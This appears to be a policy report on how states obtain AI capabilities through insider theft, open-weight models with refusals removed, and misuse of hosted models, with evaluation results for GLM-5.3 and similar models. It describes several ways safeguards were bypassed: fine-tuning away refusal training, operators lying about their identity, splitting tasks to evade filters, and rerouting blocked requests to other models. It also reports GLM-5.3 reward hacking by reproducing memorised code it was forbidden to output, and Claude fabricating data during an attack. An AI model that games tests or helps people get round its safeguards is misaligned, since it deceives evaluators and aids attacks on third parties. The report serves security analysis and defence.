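The OpenAI case most resembles espionage as most people picture it. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that the company found a recording device in an executive conference room on 30 September and traced it to an employee, a Saudi national, whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. OpenAI described the device as sophisticated and said it had evidence that he planned to place more but no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Whoever planted it apparently wanted conversations, a low-volume leak that a limit on outgoing data would miss. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*,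 reported that a court filing showed the engineer had a one-way ticket out of the country.

The arrested Saudi OpenAI employee is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, not espionage. The government had not said whether he was acting alone or for a foreign state, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Saudi Arabia is an American partner, so a company that watches only for Chinese or Russian recruits could miss other countries' interest in its secrets.

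Stolen secrets can also reach a foreign buyer through a broker. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, and his company Matrix, which trades as Operation Zero, over trade secrets stolen from an American company. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that this was the first use of the law that the State Department later applied to Zhisuan. An employee who sells through a broker never has to meet an intelligence officer, and prosecutors have a harder time showing which government, if any, received the material.

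Prosecutors struggle even when a state owns the defendant. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Court records are therefore a poor guide to how often states recruit insiders. They mostly cover people who were careless, and a court can convict a thief without learning whom the theft was meant to help.

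### Lawful hiring

Employees can legally take much of the same knowledge with them when they change jobs. In August 2022 the chairman of the start-up that had hired Ding asked him whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was partly right, because American law does not stop people from using their general skill and experience in a new job. It does protect a specific trade secret, even if someone carries it away in memory. California law also voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

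Even the prosecutors in Ding's case drew this distinction. Casey Boome told the jury that people may leave Google and start a company in China, and that "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed." They may not take technology that belongs to someone else. The same distinction applies to talent programmes, which the indictment describes as Chinese government schemes that offer salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. Bringing that knowledge is illegal only if it includes secrets.

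Knowledge does not always transfer well to a new employer. Before Ding found a job, a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies. One turned him down because he lacked experience with graphics chips, and another worried that Google's engineers might not adapt elsewhere because its systems were so specific to the company. A state that wants to reproduce a frontier laboratory would probably need a team whose members know different parts of the work, and it can try to hire one openly. No public count exists of researchers who have taken frontier methods home with them, but much more knowledge probably leaves lawfully than through theft, since nobody has to hide it.

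### Defences against insiders

RAND treats compartments as the main defence. Each employee sees only the research their work requires, so a planted employee can betray only part of it. Ding took material that Google already restricted to staff whose duties involved it, and he was one of them. Narrower compartments might have reduced how much he took, but they would not have prevented the theft. Compartments also slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. RAND warns that internal AI assistants with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted material to unauthorised staff.

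Requiring two people to be present for access to the most sensitive material makes copying files riskier for a lone thief. It does little to stop either person from describing a method later, since both may legitimately learn it. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strict measures work and are expensive, but disagreed over whether any particular company's secrets are worth the disruption.

Vetting new staff seems to offer limited protection, because checks at hiring can't detect an intention that somebody forms later. Ding had worked in the American chip industry for years before Google hired him, and he began copying files three years after he joined. The man accused at OpenAI had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that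 U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. Continuing checks might detect a later change in intention, but they would require watching every employee's habits.

The strictest vetting would also exclude many of the companies' researchers. RAND's top security level calls for staff with security clearances or an equivalent, and US clearances are generally open only to citizens. Dwoskin and colleagues report that the industry has long depended on foreign nationals, and that in April a member of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted them to have a faster path to citizenship. The June 2026 US government order on Anthropic's strongest models was cruder still because it excluded people by nationality, including the company's own foreign staff.

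Nationality is also a poor guide to guilt. Under its China Initiative, the Justice Department prosecuted a series of academics of Chinese origin, mostly without success, before the Biden administration ended the program in 2022. At an April 2025 hearing in Ding's case, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

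Suspicion can push researchers to work for a rival state. During Ding's trip to China, one of his employees compared him to Qian Xuesen, an American-educated rocket engineer who left the United States during the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s. Qian later helped China build its first satellite and its first intercontinental missile. A researcher driven out of an American laboratory could take their knowledge to a rival without breaking the law.

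Reporting channels cost far less. RAND includes whistleblower protection in its second security level, and a tip exposed Ding after Google's automated monitoring had missed him. Colleagues are well placed to notice odd behaviour, but they need to know which behaviour to report. Ding's intern, who unwittingly helped hide his absence, told the court that she did not know he was raising money for a start-up in China. A company can train staff to report requests like Ding's whoever makes them, without treating any nationality as a warning sign. Google's closed investigation shows that someone must also check the employee's explanation.

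## Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

A state can download an open-weight model without breaking into anything or recruiting an insider, which can end in an arrest, because the developer has offered the model to everyone. The strongest of these models now come from Chinese companies, and China's government could probably get a version without safeguards by asking. This route therefore matters most to states that can't build such models themselves, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

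### Why safeguards do not bind someone who holds the weights

A downloaded model comes without the filters, monitoring and account bans that a supplier applies to a hosted one. AISI pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer who publishes weights also permanently loses the ability to improve the safeguards as weaknesses are found.

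The main safeguard that comes with the weights is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This training leaves the underlying skills in place. Someone who downloads the weights can adjust them again, and undoing the refusals takes far less work than teaching the model to hack. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible.

The developer also cannot change the defences in a model's weights after release, while anyone with a copy can keep trying to remove them on private machines for as long as they like.

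A state may not even need to remove the refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, which Z.ai released in June, refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Security staff also build exploits to test their own systems, so no one can tell from the task alone who is asking or why. CAISI tested the model only as Z.ai released it, and regards the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

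GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI measured how far the model complied but not whether its answers were right, so the result doesn't show that a weapons programme would learn anything from those answers.

### What removal and use cost

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at "a few thousand dollars in compute". This is the best-known estimate, and the report's foreword states it without a calculation, but it is plausible. Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities, and GLM-5.3 is many times larger.

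Bypassing the safeguards may cost even less than removing them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricted release, so this contrast serves its interests, but the security firm Irregular also saw no refusals when it gave GLM-5.3 hacking tasks.

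These sums are small compared with what a state would spend to use the model heavily. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Japan's AI Safety Institute spent about 74 hours and an estimated $679 running GLM-5.3 on 41 exploit-building tasks, or about $17 per task, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

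A state that wanted privacy would run the model on its own chips. Accounts of GLM-5.3's size range from 320 billion weights, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, to 700 billion, in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with one byte per weight. At that precision, GLM-5.3 would take up 320 to 700 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H200 chips.

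### How far behind the open models are

The quality of the models that developers choose to publish limits this route. AISI's July study, which used two kinds of test, was its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the hardest ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

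The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore probably longer than AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

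AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI thinks its July estimate slightly understates the open models' capabilities, since it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

Next was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes tested together shortly before its weights were due out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20.

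In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

For these tests, the institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the closed models have. A hostile state cannot normally buy access to a closed model without those safeguards, so the gap between the open-weight models it can download and the closed models it can buy access to is smaller than these scores suggest.

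### GLM-5.3

AISI warned in July that its results didn't show whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and several testers have since placed it close to Mythos Preview.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time only selected security partners could use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would open the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. Such a programme can restrict access to Z.ai's own service but not to other people's copies, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model. It then released the weights under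 the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to post-training, and Axios reports that this included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. The effect is clear on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points per task depending on how far the attack gets. The table gives scores as a percentage of the maximum.

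| Model | Weights | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 33% | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 52% | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 61% | CAISI, best of three attempts |
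| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | Z.ai |

The testers used different settings, so small differences between their scores mean little. But every tester that scored GLM-5.3 put it far above GLM-5.2, which was released two months earlier and has the same base model. A state with enough chips and skilled staff could in principle make a similar improvement to a downloaded model, without waiting for the next release. Few governments have a team as experienced as Z.ai's, but pre-training, which is most of the expensive work, would already be done.

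CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Anthropic's study, published on 29 September, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the underlying counts as 50 and 56 successes out of 410 attempts each, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too risky for general release.

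Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, combines many test results into one index and estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by six to seven months.

| Tester | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
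| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | None named | About 4 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | None named | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, probably because the testers weight skills differently. The Anthropic comparison covers only exploit-building, which Z.ai had trained the model to do well, and long attacks on whole networks seem to be harder for it. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

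These measurements cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying its estimate to other abilities. Open-weight models could lag by more or less in helping with biological weapons.

### How reliable the scores are

The Japanese institute's test of GLM-5.3 nearly produced a misleading result. In the first run the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The institute found from the logs that the model had submitted nothing in 32 of the 41 tasks. After staff changed three settings in the software that passed tasks and results to the model, the average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2.

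If the institute had published the first result, defenders would have believed that the new model was harmless. The institute concluded that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks it, particularly when anyone can download the model and change its tools and settings. A hostile state would have good reason to keep adjusting them.

Other problems make the scores look too high. The vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are already public, so a model's training data may have included the fixes or even finished exploits. The test also runs V8 without the protections that surround it in a real browser, so taking over V8 would not be enough to take over somebody's computer.

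Irregular found direct evidence of memorisation in one set of tests, in which its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. When they reviewed the successful runs, they found that code reconstructed from memory had contributed to roughly 80% of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This broke no rule, but the scores partly reflect how well the model remembered the original code, which would not help it with software it had never seen. Irregular had observed the same thing in closed models.

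In separate tests, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a rule that the test depends on. The finding makes GLM-5.3's scores less reliable, but it offers potential victims little reassurance. A state that used the model would also have trouble keeping it within bounds, for instance if the state wanted an intrusion to stay quiet or affect only one target.

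High scores for finding flaws are also a poor guide to whether a model can build usable attacks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But noze notes that in the original CyberGym paper, manual checks of 759 crashes in real software confirmed only nine new flaws. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour test of building attacks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

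### Estimating the risk before release

A developer can alter its own model as an attacker would and then test the result, which outside testers have mostly not done. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared these versions with other models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

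The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. The researchers also compared the altered versions with existing open-weight models and found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from such models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish the weights.

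The approach has a clear advantage over testing the model as released, because it also covers what a capable attacker could turn the weights into. OpenAI's staff know their model and have more chips than most attackers, so if they couldn't make it dangerous, most attackers probably couldn't either, at least at the time.

But such an estimate can go out of date, because training methods and scaffolding keep improving and nobody can recall the weights. GLM-5.2 was released in June, and by August more training had produced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. A team that studied GLM-5.2 before its release would have had to foresee that gain.

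Comparing a model with others already available also has a weakness. If each release adds only a little to what people can already download, every developer can reasonably conclude that its own model is safe to publish, even as open models become much more capable over a year. An absolute limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem, though someone must still decide where to set it.

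### Use in real attacks

The two House committees present South Korea as an early warning. Their report describes breaches at several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source AI security-testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

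This account is second-hand, and the details don't settle who was responsible. Criminals rob banks far more often than governments do, though North Korea also robs them. The presence of a DeepSeek model doesn't show that the attacker had removed its safeguards or even downloaded it, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet. But if the reports are right, the attacker got into large banks without the best available open model. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 better at hacking than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.3 was already free to download. A lag of some months may not matter much against ordinary targets.

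Open models have reportedly been used in other attacks. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The Japanese institute cites a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over. The attackers then don't have to buy chips, and the owner of the cloud account pays for the computing.

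According to Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had doubted the American claims about distillation, no publicly attributed serious attack had involved GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. Blanco reports that Lambert considers this a weakness in the argument for banning open models. It counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time for a state operation, and many intrusions are discovered much later. Investigators may also be unable to tell which downloaded model an attacker used.

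### The dispute over open release

Defenders have gained from open models too. The best example followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. When Hugging Face investigated it, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to examine malicious code and trace what attackers did, and a filter can misclassify this work as an attack. Strict safeguards can therefore block a victim when it urgently needs help, while a state with a downloaded model faces no such obstacle.

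Z.ai makes defence the main argument for its release. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote, adding that it must also have "an open shield". The company's count doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release but accept that the model's abilities can help defenders.

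Open weights also benefit researchers. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and study it on its own servers, without asking Z.ai's permission or relying on its service. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research that requires looking inside a model.

The other large benefit of open models is independence. AISI points out that an organisation can run an open model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its needs, and rely on a version nobody else can change or withdraw. For a hospital or a small country, that may matter more than having the newest model. The House committees doubt this independence when the developers are Chinese. They note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and they compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove.

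Critics of release mostly accept these benefits but argue that hacking ability is a special case. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a warning about open models with near-frontier hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. AISI calls the risk of misuse from highly capable open models persistent and irreversible, and values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave defenders time by restricting the release of Mythos Preview, while Z.ai's partners had two weeks. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had comparable models.

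OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models, so free competitors of similar quality hurt their business. Their argument doesn't depend on their motives, though, and AISI, which sells nothing, also worries about losing control of dangerous models. The disagreement is about whether a delay gives defenders enough time to justify its drawbacks. Finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until its owner installs a fix, which may take years for old equipment in a hospital or power station. A delay of a few months would help a large software company much more than it would help a hospital or power station.

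A commentary in Lawfare, the national security publication, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and argues that better security for government and private systems would then matter more than strong safeguards or export bans.

The measured lag supports much of this argument, since restricting one company's model seems to give defenders about four to seven months before an open model catches up. But restriction is still useful if defenders use that time well, and improving security is slow and expensive, so an early start helps. The argument against restriction is also weaker for biological weapons, because defenses against a new disease can't be deployed like a software update.

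Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models, but Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one, and Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3. Beijing would have more influence, and the House committees mention reports that it has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could leave Russia, Iran and North Korea without the next version unless China exempted them, but they could keep using any copy of GLM-5.3 they already had.

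## Misusing models that companies host

A state with an account at an American AI company can use that company's newest public model on the day it comes out, while a state relying on its own copy of GLM-5.3 has to wait for somebody to publish a better model. The state with the account needs no chips of its own, because the model runs in the company's data centre, and it pays only a subscription or a fee per request.

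OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in China, so a Chinese operator must first get an account by deception. The operator then faces all the supplier's safeguards at once: refusals, filters (often separate programs called classifiers), monitoring and bans.

The supplier also normally records what each customer asks, but some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which it doesn't store the content of their requests. Anthropic has found state-linked researchers working through a service with such an agreement.

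### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

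The group used its own software to run many copies of Claude at once. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and made a few other decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it and which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People supplied 1% to 14% of the working time in those two examples. Anthropic's overall estimate for people is a little higher, at 10% to 20% of the effort, perhaps because people also had to set up each campaign.

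Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to spend time checking everything. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators got past Claude's refusal training by lying about who they were. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so a filter that examines one request at a time will miss this kind of attack. The scale of the work exposed them, because at its peak the operation sent several requests a second, far more than people could have typed. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and the authorities. By then the group had broken into some of its targets.

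Some security specialists doubted the account. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, which defenders could have searched for in their own systems. Both objections have some force. Anthropic worked out the 80% to 90% figure from the timing and volume of requests, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation. That figure also measures how much work was done, not how hard it was. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, and it failed against most of its targets.

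### What the companies have reported since

Anthropic's next major report, in September 2026, answered part of the criticism by listing technical traces for several operations, and gave more detail about results. The Russian group that the company linked to Midnight Blizzard took mail from at least eight organisations, a drone developer's proprietary software, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Anthropic says the group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing ways to detect their tools, but this group could get around a new detection with little effort.

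In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team had described the method that the Russian group used to steal data from hotel guests. This description supports Anthropic's account of the theft but does not cover AI's role in it.

The same Anthropic report describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Their automated search for unknown flaws in network equipment found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The foreign military documents they collected matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but they carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China, which would be odd for a government spy unit. They may have been contractors, trainees or ambitious students.

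Google has reported similar evidence. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, a criminal who planned to use it against many victims at once. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes the company's September finding that both criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. If criminals now have the reach that states once had, hosted models help weak states more than strong ones, which already had skilled hackers.

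OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing and malware, and that attackers increasingly combined several companies' models. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are mostly about propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a case study of what China calls "cyber special operations", in which a person linked to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

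OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more Chinese groups. The first probably worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments. It posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity prices. Few real people responded to either group's campaign. OpenAI builds data centres, so it has an interest in linking their opponents to Beijing, although it acknowledged that the data centre campaign exploited concerns Americans already had.

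OpenAI's latest disclosure, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dates from 8 October 2026 and covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. The centre's local staff wrote much of its published material and apparently didn't know whom they worked for. ChatGPT helped with other work, including fake leaked documents.

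The companies publish few figures on such use. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served a weapons programme. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of Anthropic's data on 832 accounts that had misused Claude, 67.3% used AI to write malware and 6.5% used it to move through networks they had already entered. Those figures don't separate states from criminals.

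Mishcon de Reya warns that skilled attackers may choose models that nobody monitors, and OpenAI found that China's strategy for its cyber special operations favours running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. The operators whom American companies catch may therefore be the less careful ones.

### How long it takes to get past the safeguards

AISI tests safeguards partly by timing how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. In December 2025 the institute reported that this time had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN (2025). AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Computer Weekly reported that the gains came over several generations of models and that protection varied widely between companies.

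*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives more detailed figures. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to test them. Later measurements come from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report on the same team, and from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend.

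| Tester | Safeguards tested | Effort to get past them |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Some frontier models | 10 minutes |
| AISI, 2025 | The same developers' models, six months later | 7 hours |
| AISI, 2025 | Protection against biological misuse | 5 hours |
| AISI, 2025 | Protection against other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| AISI, May 2026 | The newest ChatGPT, for hacking advice | About 6 hours |
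| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak below about $14,000 |

FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and found that the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold. Only Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. If $14,000 is the top of the range, getting this help from the model with the weakest safeguards would have cost an attacker less than about $140. A state that meets strong safeguards at one company can go to another, so the weakest safeguards on any capable model matter more than the average.

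More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Davies compared models' capability with their resistance to jailbreaks and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. He attributes gains in resistance to companies' engineering work on safeguards.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. The results concern one known jailbreak, so they are weak evidence of what a patient expert could achieve with a new one.

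An intelligence service could easily spare seven hours of expert work. But a spy has to worry about losing an account, which a tester at AISI probably doesn't, and monitoring is designed to detect long series of failed attempts. Each time the company fixes a jailbreak, a state may have to repeat the work to regain access.

Bans have limited effect. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that resold its models to virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Some of the virologists worked at military institutions. The operator was back within days. Operators also use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, and one politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The customer whose key was stolen pays for the computing, and the supplier's records attribute the use to that customer.

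The same Anthropic report is the best public evidence of how filters perform against state-linked scientists. It describes five cases of biological work with possible military uses.

- On the virologists' platform, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a virus spread more easily and better evade the immune system. The platform's developer then arranged for such requests to go to a competitor's model, and Claude later helped to edit the project's research outputs.
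- A researcher who planned to adapt avian influenza to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical.
- A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. It took about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, so the classifiers let it through.
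- Two researchers in state-supported programmes worked on toxins and venoms largely without hindrance, since Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

Anthropic doesn't say that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their countries and institutions. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably detect an expert's intentions in a field where the same experiment might lead to a vaccine or a weapon. For the most advanced biological abilities, it now thinks the only safe method is to know who the customer is.

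The model's own refusals have a similar weakness. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic, whose network Anthropic links to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, used Claude to write material for a local radio station. Claude refused to help him name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. He went ahead with a version that relied on anonymous sources.

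### Mythos Preview and trusted access

A company that doubts its filters can limit who gets the model. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and that it said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The partners were to use the model to repair important software before attackers had a similar one.

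The developer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). He noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and argued that other models would soon catch up. Others suspected a sales pitch. InfoQ (2026) cited an online discussion that compared the announcement to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI had also held back over safety concerns. Nobody outside the programme could check the benchmarks or tell whether the model was good value for anything except finding flaws.

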